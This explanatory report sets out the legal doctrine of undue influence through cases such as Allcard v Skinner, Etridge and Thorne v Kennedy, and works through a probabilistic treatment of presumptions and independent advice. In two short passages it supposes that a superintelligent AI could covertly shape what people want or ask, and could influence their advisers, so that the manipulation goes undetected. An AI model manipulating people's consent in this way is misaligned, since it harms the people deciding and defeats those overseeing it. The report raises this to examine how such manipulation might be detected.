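# Undue influence in law as a model for detecting manipulation by superintelligent AI

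## What is undue influence?

Undue influence is influence over another person's decision that the law treats as improper, so that a court can set aside the resulting gift, contract or will. English judges developed the doctrine in the courts of equity, then a separate system that could give relief where the common law offered none. Australian courts apply it too. In a typical case, a stronger party has influence over a weaker party who trusts, depends on or is vulnerable to them. For example, a patient might give a house to a doctor, and the patient's children might later ask a court to undo the gift. Wills have their own version of the doctrine, with different requirements.

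### Allcard v Skinner

The leading case, *Allcard v Skinner*, reached the English Court of Appeal in 1887. In 1868, Miss Allcard's wealthy father died, and her priest, the Reverend Mr Nihill, introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood that did charitable work in London (Allen, *Allcard v Skinner*, 2022). She began as an outside associate who visited the poor. She became a full sister in August 1871, according to a trial report in the *Evening Star*, a newspaper archived in New Zealand's Papers Past.

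The rule of poverty required each full member to give up everything she owned, although she did not have to give it to the sisterhood. The rule of obedience required her to treat the voice of the Lady Superior, Miss Skinner, as the voice of God, and to take any reproof on her knees and in silence. Ridge (2003) notes in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* that she also promised not to seek advice from outsiders without Miss Skinner's consent.

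Miss Allcard gave Miss Skinner money and railway stock, most of it between 1871 and 1874, and made a will in her favour. The gifts, which Miss Allcard later valued at £10,171, were almost all her property. Most of what she gave went on the sisterhood's charitable work, and neither Miss Skinner nor Mr Nihill benefited personally. Convent life disappointed Miss Allcard. The *Evening Star*'s correspondent described three months at the washtub from six in the morning until nine at night. She asked to leave more than once, and Miss Skinner told her she was bound to the sisterhood for life.

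Miss Allcard left the sisterhood in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that her first Catholic director had talked her out of reclaiming the money. She let the matter rest until another former sister, a Miss Merriman, recovered her own property. Miss Allcard made her claim in March 1885 and issued a writ that August, about six years after leaving.

Justice Kekewich, who tried the case, found no undue influence. He thought she had resolved to devote her fortune to the sisterhood before she came under its rules, knew what she was doing, and had talked to her brother, a barrister. He conceded that she would have rejected any advice against the gifts as a temptation of the devil.

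The appeal concerned only two gifts of railway stock from 1874, and the Court of Appeal disagreed with Kekewich about them. Lord Justice Bowen thought that he had looked at the wrong moment. The court had to examine Miss Allcard's condition when she made the gift, and by then she was living under vows. All three appeal judges accepted that Miss Skinner and Mr Nihill had behaved entirely properly, but they still applied a presumption of undue influence. Under this presumption, a court infers from the relationship and the transaction that the stronger party abused their influence, unless that party rebuts the inference. The relationship here was one of total spiritual obedience, and the gift was most of a fortune. Miss Skinner's best rebuttal would have been that someone outside the sisterhood had advised Miss Allcard, but the sisterhood's rule made such advice almost impossible. Lord Justice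 Lindley observed that nobody independent had ever told her that her vows had no legal force, or that she could not get her property back if she left. He thought it impossible to say what she would have done had she known.

Miss Allcard still lost, because judges in equity refuse relief to claimants who wait unreasonably long (laches) or whose conduct shows that they have accepted the transaction (acquiescence). Lindley held that she could not resist the pressure while it lasted, but that she could reclaim the gifts once it had gone. The pressure had gone by 1879, but she then did nothing for six years, and Lindley and Bowen held that this delay barred her claim. Lord Justice Cotton dissented and would have allowed part of it.

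*Allcard* is a borderline case of undue influence. Ridge, reviewing the later Australian cases on religious influence, finds none quite like it, because in *Allcard* the donor and recipient shared a charitable purpose and nobody profited. Some of the Australian cases involve plain exploitation, such as one from 1986 in which a religious leader persuaded a follower to provide security for the leader's own bank debts. Lindley admitted that he was going a long way for a woman whose every act he could trace to her own willing submission. Allen criticises the judges for never settling when religious influence becomes undue. Later courts could therefore fail to protect exploited believers, or take away a sincere gift from an honest church.

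### Beyond threats and lies

The common law once defined duress as little more than physical violence, and fraud required a deception. A person who had been neither threatened nor deceived had no legal complaint, even if someone else completely controlled their choices. Judges in equity went further, as Lord Nicholls explained in the leading opinion in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the main modern English authority. They asked whether the stronger party had secured the other's agreement by unacceptable means, whether or not those means involved force or lies.

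Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, gave that inquiry its classic form in *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807). A widow had settled property on a clergyman who had taken over the management of her affairs. Eldon was willing to assume that she had meant to do it. He asked "how the intention was produced", rather than whether she knew what she was doing. He also asked whether her advisers had taken the care on her behalf that their position demanded. Sir Samuel Romilly, arguing the case, said that even a parent's authority was weak compared with that of a spiritual adviser, who could work on a believer's hope of heaven and fear of hell.

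Most influence is lawful. If a daughter spends a year arguing that her father should sell a house that is too big for him, and he comes to agree, she has lawfully persuaded him. But if he depends on her for everything and signs whatever she puts in front of him, and she has him sign the house over to her, a court will examine the transaction more closely. Lord Nicholls said that influence is undue when the resulting consent cannot fairly be treated as an expression of the person's free will. He added that no more precise test was possible, because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

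Several related doctrines also release people from bargains, for other reasons. Duress requires an illegitimate threat, such as a threat to hurt someone unless they sign. Misrepresentation requires a false statement, as when a husband tells his wife that a charge on their home secures £60,000 of his debts when it actually secures £135,000. She makes her own decision, but bases it on false information. Lord Bingham, also in *Etridge*, thought that proper procedures by a lender could virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but could only reduce the risk that he had overborne her. Explaining the transaction to her can correct a false belief, but is much less effective at freeing her from his influence.

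Incapacity concerns only the weaker party's mind. A man with advanced dementia who no longer grasps that he owns a house cannot validly give it away, even to someone who has never tried to influence him. In an unconscionable bargain, the stronger party knowingly exploits the other's serious disadvantage. The two may be strangers, as when a dealer buys a valuable painting for a few pounds from someone who is obviously drunk. Undue influence is the hardest of these defects to detect because it can arise where the weaker party is sober, competent, correctly informed and under no threat.

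### Actual and presumed undue influence

A claimant can establish undue influence in two ways. The first, called actual undue influence, is to prove the improper conduct itself. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes, and the man who held them threatened to prosecute the son unless the father granted a mortgage. The House of Lords upheld the cancellation of the agreement. The parties in such cases need no earlier relationship. These cases overlap with the modern law of duress.

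The second way is presumed undue influence, the kind in *Allcard*. The claimant shows that one party had gained ascendancy over the other or held the other's trust, and that the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily explain the transaction. The court may then infer that the influence was abused. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), an impoverished father had persuaded his inexperienced children to put up their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. Justice Fry found no direct proof of pressure, but he ruled for the children because none of them was wholly free of their father's control, none seemed to know anything about business, and the father did not come to court to explain himself.

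The same facts can support both routes. In *McCulloch v Fern* (2001), an Australian case, the leader of a sect used physical and psychological pressure to convince a follower that God wanted her to make a gift towards the leader's mortgage. Justice Palmer relied on the presumption and found actual undue influence in the alternative. In the House of Lords, Lord Nicholls treated the presumption as a way of proving undue influence, with no separate wrong behind it. Ridge hopes that Australian courts will not follow the House of Lords in merging the two, and lawyers still disagree about whether presumed undue influence implies any wrongdoing.

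### The problem of proof

Ordinarily, whoever alleges a wrong must prove it. In *Allcard*, Lindley relaxed that rule because people exercise undue influence in circumstances that make proof impossible.

Often the only witnesses to a gift are the person who made it and the person who received it. The Court of Appeal case *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) is typical. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, had come to depend on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, who shopped and cooked for him. On the day he went into hospital in September 1999 he told her, by her account, to cash in his investments and keep the proceeds. She did so with the help of her son, a former bank manager. The sum was £297,005, nearly 92% of Mr Pritler's liquid assets, and the sales exposed him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, far more than the cash he had left. He died in November, having told nobody but Mrs Osborn directly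 that he meant to make the gift.

There may also have been nothing for a witness to see. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person who trusts another enough may be willing to agree to whatever the other proposes, without overt persuasion. The weaker party may not notice anything either, because a wish that someone else has planted can feel like their own. In the Australian case *Quek v Beggs* (1990), Mrs Quek was terminally ill and estranged from her children when she gave most of her assets to her Baptist pastor, believing that God had asked her to. She never changed her mind, and her children sued after her death. Ridge suggests that, on a generous reading, the pastor sincerely shared her belief. If so, neither of them could have testified to any abuse.

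A person may fully understand the implications of a large gift and still be acting under another's undue influence, as Lord Nicholls said in *Etridge*. In *Hammond*, the trial judge found that Mr Pritler still had the intellect to decide for himself and had raised the idea of a gift several times over nearly a year without prompting. The judge concluded that he had acted freely, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and set the gift aside. Lord Justice Ward adopted a textbook's remark that the problem in such cases is a lack of independence, not a lack of understanding. *Hammond* is an imperfect illustration because nobody had told Mr Pritler how large the gift was or what it would cost him in tax, so his understanding was defective too.

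Courts respond by shifting the evidential burden, which is the need to produce evidence on a point or have the court infer it against you. On Lord Nicholls's account, the claimant always carries the separate burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Once the claimant proves the relationship and the unexplained transaction, the stronger party must produce evidence, and one who stays silent, like the father in *Bainbrigge*, will probably lose. Lord Nicholls compared this to negligence cases in which the accident itself suggests that someone was careless. Judges do not always distinguish the two burdens. Ward, for example, wrote only that the burden of proof was on Mrs Osborn.

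If the stronger party has no adequate answer, the usual remedy is rescission, in which the court undoes the transaction and returns the parties, as far as possible, to where they were. Mrs Osborn had to give up the money, and her son was liable for the £106,000 she had passed to him. Kekewich said in *Allcard* that if he had found undue influence, he would have ordered even innocent holders to return the property. Rescission has limits, including delay such as Miss Allcard's.

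The same problem arises in a more severe form when we ask whether humans could ever safely agree terms with a superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, including persuasion. They might read and understand every clause it proposed, feel no pressure and accept. Miss Allcard might have said much the same about herself in 1874. But if the system had shaped what they wanted or which questions they thought to ask, their sincere belief that they had chosen freely would be very weak evidence that they had, and perhaps no human observer could detect the system's influence. Judges in equity have spent more than two centuries deciding whether to trust a person's consent when nobody can prove how it came about. They examine the relationship and the bargain, then make the stronger party account for both.

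## When do courts presume it?

For lifetime gifts and contracts, English courts use a two-step test, which Lord Nicholls set out for the House of Lords in *Etridge*. In each of the eight appeals before the House, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Judges had struggled for years to decide when such facts raise a presumption, so Lord Nicholls went back to first principles. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's review that covers a Supreme Court decision of June 2025, still lists *Etridge* among the most prominent cases.

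Courts presume undue influence when there is a relationship of influence and a transaction that calls for explanation. A claimant who cannot establish both can still win with other evidence of undue influence, but she cannot rely on the presumption.

### A relationship of influence

Most claimants have to prove the relationship on the facts. Lord Nicholls declined to list the relationships that qualify. He agreed with the contract scholar Sir Guenter Treitel that a court should ask how much trust one person placed in the other, whatever the type of relationship. A bank manager, for example, does not normally have this kind of influence over a customer, but might in exceptional cases. Trust is not essential either, because a stronger party can also exploit someone who is merely vulnerable. Lord Nicholls collected the words judges had used for the weaker party's position (reliance, dependence,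 vulnerability) and the stronger party's (ascendancy, domination, control), and said none of them covered every case.

*Rescuing ‘Fiduciary’ Undue Influence Law in Australia* (Bigwood, 2026) describes an Australian case, *Wu v Wu* (2024), that shows what such proof can look like. In 2009 an elderly couple transferred their jointly owned Canberra home to their daughter Angela for a stated price of $1.225 million, which she never paid. Mr Wu was 85 and had no other significant assets. He spoke little English, could not read complicated documents in English, and deferred to his wife on every financial decision. He sued in 2020, after his wife's death. The Australian Capital Territory Court of Appeal held that Mrs Wu had stood in a relationship of influence over her husband, and that Angela could not keep the benefit of that influence even if she had known nothing about it.

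In a few protected relationships, the claimant need only prove that the relationship existed. Courts then presume that a parent had influence over a child, a guardian over a ward, a trustee over a beneficiary, a solicitor over a client, or a doctor over a patient. The stronger party cannot rebut this presumption of influence. A solicitor who accepts a house from a client cannot rebut it even by showing that she was a hard-headed businesswoman who never trusted him. Lord Nicholls justified this strictness on the grounds that the weaker party in these relationships is vulnerable and dependent, and that people in that position do not normally make large gifts to the other. He listed these relationships only as examples. Chief Justice Latham gave a similar list in the High Court of Australia's *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936) and included religious influence.

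The second reason explains why husband and wife are not on the list. Judges knew that husbands often had the opportunity to gain influence over their wives and use it unfairly. But a wife may give her husband a great deal out of affection without anyone finding it strange, whereas most people would wonder why a patient had given her doctor a house. A wife must therefore prove that her husband had influence over her, though the court will take account of the opportunities that marriage gave him. In 1931 an English judge remarked that a wife with evidence that her husband had taken unfair advantage of her would not find it difficult to get relief.

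Engaged couples used to be on the list of relationships in which courts presume undue influence. An English judge put them there in 1848, when the presumption protected a woman against her fiancé. In 1961 Lord Evershed refused to apply it because the position of women had changed so much. The High Court of Australia took the same view in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a case about agreements that a wealthy property developer had required his fiancée to sign. The judges said that people become engaged in such varied circumstances that common experience no longer supports presuming that either has given up their will to the other. Ms Thorne still won, on direct evidence of how she had come to sign. Judges therefore base the list partly on their beliefs about how people in a given relationship usually behave, and revise it when those beliefs change.

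### A transaction calling for explanation

The second step comes from Lord Justice Lindley's judgment in *Allcard*, a case in which Miss Allcard had given away almost everything she owned. Lindley said that a court will not set aside a small gift to a trusted person without some proof that the recipient used their influence. But if the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient must justify it.

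In *Etridge*, counsel asked the House of Lords to drop this step. Lord Nicholls refused, because courts would then have to presume undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas or birthday present, or a client agreed to pay a solicitor's reasonable fees. Such transactions give no sign that anything is wrong, and he thought people would rightly ridicule a law that treated them as suspect.

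By then Lindley's test had acquired a misleading name from the House of Lords' decision in *National Westminster Bank Plc v Morgan* (1985). Mr Morgan's business had unsteady finances, and he and his wife had fallen behind on their mortgage. Early in 1978, after their building society had obtained an order for possession of the house, the bank agreed to pay the society off with a loan of £14,500 for about five weeks, secured on the house. The branch manager visited Mrs Morgan at home, and she signed the charge over the house. When the bank later claimed the house, she said that the manager had unduly influenced her.

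The Court of Appeal accepted her defence, but the House of Lords rejected it. Lord Scarman held that a claimant who relies on the presumption must also show that the transaction was to her "manifest disadvantage", meaning one serious enough to require an answer. Mrs Morgan's transaction had saved her home at a commercial rate of interest. He also found that she and the manager had never gone beyond an ordinary banking relationship. Callaghan, in *Manifest disadvantage in undue influence*, argued in 1995 that this finding was enough to decide the case without a ruling on disadvantage.

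In *Bank of Credit and Commerce International v Aboody* (1990), the Court of Appeal then extended the requirement of manifest disadvantage even to claimants who had proved actual undue influence. Mr Aboody had bullied his wife into signing a charge on their home, but she lost because the borrowing had given the family business some hope of survival. In another case that Callaghan describes, a court found no manifest disadvantage in a moneylender's loan at 42% interest, because the loan was the claimant's last chance of keeping the family home.

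The House of Lords overruled *Aboody* in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1994). Mr Pitt had pressed his wife into mortgaging their home to buy shares. Lord Browne-Wilkinson described actual undue influence as a kind of fraud, and said that someone who commits fraud cannot defend it by arguing that the victim got a good bargain. A claimant who proves actual undue influence therefore does not have to show any disadvantage. Mrs Pitt still lost, because the lender had no notice of what her husband had done.

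Callaghan wanted the courts to abandon the disadvantage requirement in presumed cases too. In her view, the doctrine concerns how a person came to agree, and someone can be the victim of undue influence even if they sell at a fair price. That is a good reason not to make disadvantage part of the definition of undue influence, but a weaker reason to ignore it as evidence. Lord Nicholls agreed that a transaction need not be disadvantageous, but pointed out that people are unlikely to use undue influence to obtain something harmless. A sale at a fair price gives a court little reason to suspect abuse, so a claimant who wants to undo the sale should need other proof.

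Wives' guarantees caused the most trouble, because judges could not agree on whether they were disadvantageous. In a narrow sense, a wife who guarantees her husband's overdraft is plainly at a disadvantage, since she takes on a serious liability and receives nothing for it. But if the family lives on the income from his business, she may have good reason to support it. Lord Nicholls discarded the phrase "manifest disadvantage" and returned to Lindley's question about ordinary motives. He reasoned that wives often give such guarantees for good reasons, even if sometimes anxiously, so a guarantee does not ordinarily call for explanation. He also thought it natural for a husband to exaggerate a little about the prospects of his business, but held that a husband abuses his influence if his wife relies on him to make their financial decisions and he puts his own interests ahead of hers.

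Many wives in this position therefore cannot use the presumption, even if they trusted their husbands completely. Where a transaction does call for explanation, Lord Nicholls said that the worse it was for the weaker party, the more convincing the stronger party's explanation would have to be.

### Two different presumptions

Lawyers use "presumption" at both steps, which causes confusion. A court that presumes a solicitor had influence over a client has not yet presumed that he abused it.

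| | Presumption that influence existed | Presumption that influence was abused |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Protected relationships only | Any relationship of influence |
| What the claimant must prove | That the relationship existed | A transaction calling for explanation, as well as the relationship |
| Can the stronger party rebut it? | No | Yes |

Suppose a client gives her solicitor a bottle of wine at Christmas. The court presumes that he had influence over her, but has no reason to think he abused it. If she gives him her house, the court will presume abuse as well, although he may be able to show that she decided freely. If she gives the house to a neighbour who manages her money, she must prove that the neighbour had influence over her before the court will presume abuse.

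In this report, "presumption of undue influence" always means the presumption of abuse. Lord Nicholls compared it to *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a principle from the law of negligence. Suppose a barrel falls from a warehouse window and injures a passer-by. He cannot say what happened inside, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, and the people who run the warehouse are in a much better position to explain. If they offer no innocent explanation, a judge may infer negligence, in which case the passer-by has proved his case by circumstantial evidence.

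On Lord Nicholls's account, a claimant who relies on the presumption of undue influence still bears the burden of persuasion. In 1978, Lord Justice Bridge described the presumption as a tool for "bridging a gap in the evidence" when direct evidence is hard or impossible to obtain.

In *Bainbrigge v Browne*, the father never came to court to describe what he had told his children about using their inheritance as security for his debts, and he called no witness who had explained the deed to them. Without such evidence, the children's dependence and inexperience were enough for them to win.

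### The inference in odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these pieces of evidence might combine. Suppose that in 10% of cases where a patient depends on a carer, the carer abuses their influence. The odds of abuse in any one case are then 1:9. One patient gives his carer nearly everything he owns. We update the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this evidence is if abuse occurred than if it did not. If such a gift is 12 times more likely under abuse, the odds become 12:9, a probability of 57%. The carer then offers no explanation. If this silence is three times more likely from a carer who abused their influence, the odds become 36:9, a probability of 80%.

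Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 such relationships are abusive, and patients give away nearly everything in 24% of the abusive relationships and 2% of the others. That makes 240 abusive gifts and 180 innocent ones. If 60% of the abusive recipients and 20% of the innocent ones offer no explanation, 144 abusive gifts and 36 innocent ones are left unexplained. Abuse therefore occurred in 80% of the 180 unexplained cases.

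Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In this example, the gift alone raises the claim's probability above 50%, so a carer who offers no evidence in reply will lose. Honest and dishonest carers are about equally likely to receive a birthday present, so its likelihood ratio would be about 1 and the odds would stay at 1:9. Lord Nicholls gave the same reason, without the numbers, for the second step.

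The carer can also lower the odds of abuse. Suppose they answer the claim with evidence that is four times as likely if the patient decided freely as it is if there was abuse. The odds fall from 12:9 to 3:9, and the probability of abuse falls to 25%. If the gift had been more extreme, with a likelihood ratio of 36, the same evidence would leave the odds even, so the carer would need stronger evidence, as Lord Nicholls said.

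*Thorne* gives this picture some support. The main judgment explained the presumption by the common experience that where one fact is found, another usually is too. But judges have no figures for how often carers abuse their influence, and the probability of abuse in a given case depends heavily on that rate. If only 2% of carers did so, the odds of abuse would start at 1:49. The gift and the silence would raise them to 36:49, a probability of 42%, so a judge who inferred abuse in every such case would be wrong more often than right.

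A recipient's silence can also be weaker evidence of abuse than it seems. Angela Wu offered no substantive evidence that her father had acted independently of her mother, but she was living abroad when they gave her the house, so an innocent recipient in her position might have had nothing useful to say. The calculation also treats abuse as something that either happened or did not, whereas the judges in *Thorne* said that a court must decide how far one person's will had given way to another's.

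### Preventing abuse

Above all, the calculation leaves out the policy reasons for a presumption. In *Johnson v Buttress*, most of the judges relied on the presumption without finding that anyone had abused their influence.

John Buttress was a quarry labourer in Sydney who could not read or write. He had depended on his wife, and when she died in December 1930 he looked for someone else to depend on. Within about three months he had made three wills, each favouring a different person. The third favoured Mary Johnson, a relative of his wife who had been kind to her in her last illness. On 24 April 1931, when he was about 67, Mrs Johnson took him to her own solicitor's office, where he transferred his cottage to her as a gift. It was almost all he owned, and its rent, about £1 a week, was his only income. When the solicitor's clerk asked why he was giving it away, he replied that Mrs Johnson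 had been very good to his wife and that he was very fond of Mrs Johnson.

Mrs Johnson kept passing the rent on to Mr Buttress. That September he moved to land she owned in the mountains and cleared it without pay. He died in 1934, leaving everything to his niece in a later will. His son took over the niece's interest and sued to recover the cottage. The trial judge set the transfer aside because Mr Buttress had not understood that it was irrevocable. The High Court of Australia dismissed Mrs Johnson's appeal.

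Justice Dixon thought it quite possible that Mr Buttress had understood the gift and made it freely. If Mr Buttress's son had needed to prove that Mrs Johnson had actually dominated his father, Dixon would have ruled against him. But Dixon found that Mr Buttress had come to depend on her for advice and support before he made the transfer. She therefore had to show that he had made the gift independently and had understood it well, and she could not. Justice Starke reached the same result, although he doubted that there was any special relationship. He thought that the trial judge could infer unfair pressure from the facts as a whole.

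Dixon counted the gift itself as evidence of the relationship, because it showed how much Mr Buttress trusted Mrs Johnson. That is sensible, but a judge who uses a large gift to establish that one person had influence, and then multiplies the odds by the full likelihood ratio for the same gift, counts some of the evidence twice.

Dixon also put less weight on the terms of the transaction than Lord Scarman later did. He required the recipient to justify a gift only if the benefit was substantial. On Callaghan's reading, he thought the adequacy of the price in a sale was relevant to rebutting the presumption, but the claimant did not have to prove the price inadequate to raise it. In 1990 a Queensland judge declined to follow *Morgan* on manifest disadvantage. *Thorne*, however, describes the presumption much as *Etridge* does, as involving a transaction that ordinary motives cannot explain.

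Dixon gave several reasons for putting the burden on the recipient. The recipient is likely to know more than anyone else about how the gift came about. They have also chosen to accept a benefit that may well come from an abuse of trust. The two people are so close that an outsider will struggle to disentangle the giver's motives. Dixon also cited unspecified "reasons of policy", which Latham stated more directly. He said that nobody had proved that Mrs Johnson exercised undue influence, but that the transfer could not stand because the law aims to prevent possible abuses of trust. Lord Justice Cotton had said much the same in *Allcard*, in a passage that Sir Martin Nourse quoted at the start of his judgment in *Hammond v Osborn*.

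Such a rule changes how people behave before any gift is made. A solicitor who knows he will probably have to return a client's house has less reason to try to get it. Joseph Story, the nineteenth-century American judge whom Bigwood quotes, called this preventive justice, because courts remove the temptation to do wrong instead of waiting to correct the wrong afterwards. Some honest recipients also lose gifts that the giver wanted them to have. Judges who take this approach accept that loss to protect other people in the giver's position.

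Bigwood thinks that *Johnson* and *Thorne* are inconsistent. On his reading of *Johnson*, the claimant need only establish a risk of abuse. The recipient then carries the burden of persuasion on a separate question, whether the giver's consent was free and informed. In *Thorne*, the presumption is only a way of proving that undue influence occurred. The judges in *Wu* believed that *Thorne* had left the older approach intact. Bigwood would like them to be right but doubts that they are. He notes that the dispute made no difference to Mr Wu, because the court held that undue influence had been established.

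The dispute could change the outcome of a closer case, because a giver can be poorly informed even when the recipient hasn't abused their influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the recipient abused their influence, a 25% chance that the recipient was honest but the giver misunderstood the gift, and a 35% chance that the giver understood it and decided freely. The claimant loses on Lord Nicholls's account, because abuse is less likely than not, but wins on Bigwood's reading of *Johnson*, because a free and informed decision is also less likely than not.

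## How much does independent advice prove?

A stronger party facing a presumption of undue influence usually points to independent advice, meaning advice to the weaker party from someone competent who is free of the stronger party's influence and has no stake in the result. If a solicitor explained a gift to the giver in private and the giver still went ahead, the decision looks free. Lawyers have often treated such advice as a complete answer to the claim, but its value depends on what the adviser knew, what they said and how the client responded.

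Maher and Puttick (2020), in *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, ask whether independent advice is supposed to free the weaker party from the influence or only to make sure that they understand the transaction. They also ask whether the advice must actually have worked, or whether the other side need only have had reasonable grounds to think so. Courts are strict on both points when the stronger party relies on the advice, but English courts are more lenient when an outsider, such as a bank, relies on it.

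### Understanding and freedom

Suppose an old man decides to give his house to the carer he depends on. A solicitor tells him that he could not get it back and that the carer could evict him. He says he knows, and signs because he is afraid she will leave him if he refuses. The solicitor has made sure he understands the gift but has done nothing about the fear. Such cases are why Lord Nicholls, in the House of Lords, treated advice as one piece of evidence among others. He expected a solicitor's advice to give the client a proper understanding in the normal course, but whether it also had "an emancipating effect" was a question of fact in each case.

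In *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1997), Lord Justice Millett said a stronger party must show that the adviser knew all the material facts and advised the client on whether the transaction was sensible for her, as well as on what it meant. Citing Millett, Maher and Puttick add that the client must have acted on the advice. Otherwise, the influence that made her want to sign may also have made her ignore the adviser.

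*Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929) shows why the adviser's knowledge matters. An elderly woman gave property to a nephew who managed her affairs. A lawyer advised her honestly but did not know that she was giving away almost everything she owned. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the British colonies, set the gift aside. It required the advice that a competent and honest adviser would give if acting solely in her interests, and such an adviser would have wanted to know what she had left to live on. A stronger party who controls what the adviser hears can therefore defeat the purpose of the advice without speaking to the adviser. A superintelligent AI might also influence the adviser directly.

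Judges have disagreed about how much an adviser must do. In *Powell v Powell* (1900), a stepmother put strong moral pressure on a young woman, who had just turned 21, over a substantial settlement of property. Justice Farwell took a demanding view of the solicitor's task. Nearly a century later, the Court of Appeal relied on *Powell* in *Etridge*, before that case reached the House of Lords. It said that a solicitor had to satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and should start by asking whether he could sensibly advise someone in her position who was free from such influence to enter into the transaction. If he was not satisfied, he had to advise her against it. If she insisted, he had to refuse to act for her and tell the other parties, including any bank, that he had stopped.

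Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton had asked for much less in *In re Coomber* (1911). He thought it was enough for someone independent to explain the nature and consequences of the act clearly to the client. A competent adult could then decide for herself, without needing the adviser's "independent and competent approval".

Lord Nicholls preferred *Coomber*. He thought that Farwell's remarks suited a very young woman dealing with a parent, but that a wife should be free to enter an unwise transaction for her own reasons. A solicitor who thinks the transaction is against her interests should tell her so and explain why, but the decision remains hers. The solicitor should refuse to act only in exceptional cases, where it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is doing her a grievous wrong.

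This choice affects how much a court can learn from the advice. A solicitor who follows *Powell* should refuse to act if he doubts that the client is free, so his agreeing to act is some evidence that the client was free. Solicitors who follow *Coomber* will act for free and influenced clients alike, so their involvement shows little more than that the client heard an explanation. But solicitors may be bad at telling the two kinds of client apart, and under *Powell*, one who mistakes a free client for an influenced one will obstruct a gift that the client sincerely wants to make.

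### Signing against advice

In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the weaker party had excellent advice and ignored it. Ms Thorne was 36, came from Eastern Europe and had no substantial assets. Mr Kennedy was 67 and had between A$18 million and A$24 million. They met online in 2006, and she moved to Australia to marry him. About eleven days before the wedding, he told her they were going to see solicitors about a prenuptial agreement and that he would not marry her unless she signed it. By then he had flown her parents and sister to Australia, and the couple had invited their guests.

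The next day Mr Kennedy drove Ms Thorne to Ms Harrison, an independent family law solicitor, and waited outside in the car. Ms Harrison advised her in writing that she would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and that after three years without children she would get a single payment of A$50,000, which Ms Harrison called "piteously small". She also wrote that she was worried Ms Thorne was signing only to save the wedding. When they met again to go through the advice, Ms Thorne understood her to say that it was the worst agreement she had ever seen. Ms Harrison told her not to sign, but Ms Thorne signed two days later. In November Ms Thorne consulted her about a second, almost identical agreement, and Mr Kennedy telephoned during the consultation to ask how much longer Ms Thorne would be. Ms Thorne again signed against Ms Harrison's advice.

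The couple separated in 2011. The trial judge set both agreements aside, an intermediate court reversed that decision, and the High Court of Australia restored it. All seven High Court judges found that Mr Kennedy had acted unconscionably, and five of them also found undue influence. Those five thought the advice helped Ms Thorne's case. She had signed although an expert had told her the terms were grossly unreasonable, even for a prenuptial agreement, and this could support an inference that she was not acting freely.

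The advice also failed to make Ms Thorne consider that Mr Kennedy might leave her. Ms Harrison explained what would happen if he did, but Ms Thorne thought only about what she would receive if he died first. The intermediate court took this as a reason to uphold the agreements, since she had not cared about the terms on separation. It could equally suggest that her trust in him kept her from considering the most important risk. The trial judge found that she relied on Mr Kennedy "for all things" and would have had no job, visa or home in Australia without him. Maher and Puttick point out that nothing Ms Harrison said could give Ms Thorne more options.

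A client's signature can be weak or strong evidence of undue influence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a solicitor only explains an agreement, and 95% of influenced clients and 90% of free ones then sign. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a court can learn almost nothing from the signature about whether the client was influenced. Now suppose the solicitor says the agreement is terrible, and 80% of influenced clients but only 20% of free ones sign. The signature then multiplies the odds of influence by four. But if 60% of free clients would sign, rather than 20%, because they love the other person or think the solicitor is too gloomy, it multiplies the odds by only 1.33. Nobody has measured these rates, so judges must guess them from what they know of the client.

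Commentators on *Thorne* worry that the more strongly a solicitor advises against an agreement, the better the client's chances of escaping it later, so a calculating client might sign a bad agreement expecting the advice to help her get out of it. They also worry that some people might be unable to make a binding agreement at all, however good their lawyers. These are real drawbacks, but otherwise a stronger party could enforce almost any terms by paying for an hour with a solicitor. Mr Kennedy could also have offered Ms Thorne better terms or given her more time.

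### When a bank relies on the signature

The dispute is harder when the party relying on the signature did not exert the influence. A wife like those in *Etridge* is a surety, someone who promises to answer for another person's debts. If her husband unduly influenced her, the bank that later tries to take the house was not there and may not have known.

The older cases favoured the bank, which could lose its security only if it knew of the husband's conduct. But by 2001 more than two-thirds of British householders owned their homes, and many couples owned them jointly. Lord Nicholls noted that businesses with fewer than ten employees made up about 95% of all businesses, and that second mortgages were an important source of money for starting them. Banks would stop lending on jointly owned homes if wives could easily escape their guarantees, but a bank whose guarantee always held would have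 no reason to care whether a husband had abused his wife's trust.

In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1994), a husband had misled his wife about the security she was giving. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, speaking for the House of Lords, held that a lender can be "put on inquiry", which means it must take protective steps because the transaction carries a known risk of undue influence. A lender that fails to take them has constructive notice of any wrong the husband committed. A court then treats the lender as if it had known of the wrong, and the wife can set the transaction aside against the lender as well as her husband.

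He gave two reasons for putting a bank on inquiry when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. On its face the transaction gives her no financial advantage, and there is a substantial risk in such transactions that the husband has wronged her. The Court of Appeal later read these as conditions that a wife had to prove in each case. Lord Nicholls read them as the reasons for a simpler rule, that a bank is put on inquiry whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The same rule applies when a husband guarantees his wife's debts, and to unmarried couples, whether heterosexual or same-sex, if the bank knows about the relationship. It also applies when the debts belong to a company in which both spouses hold shares, even if the wife is a director.

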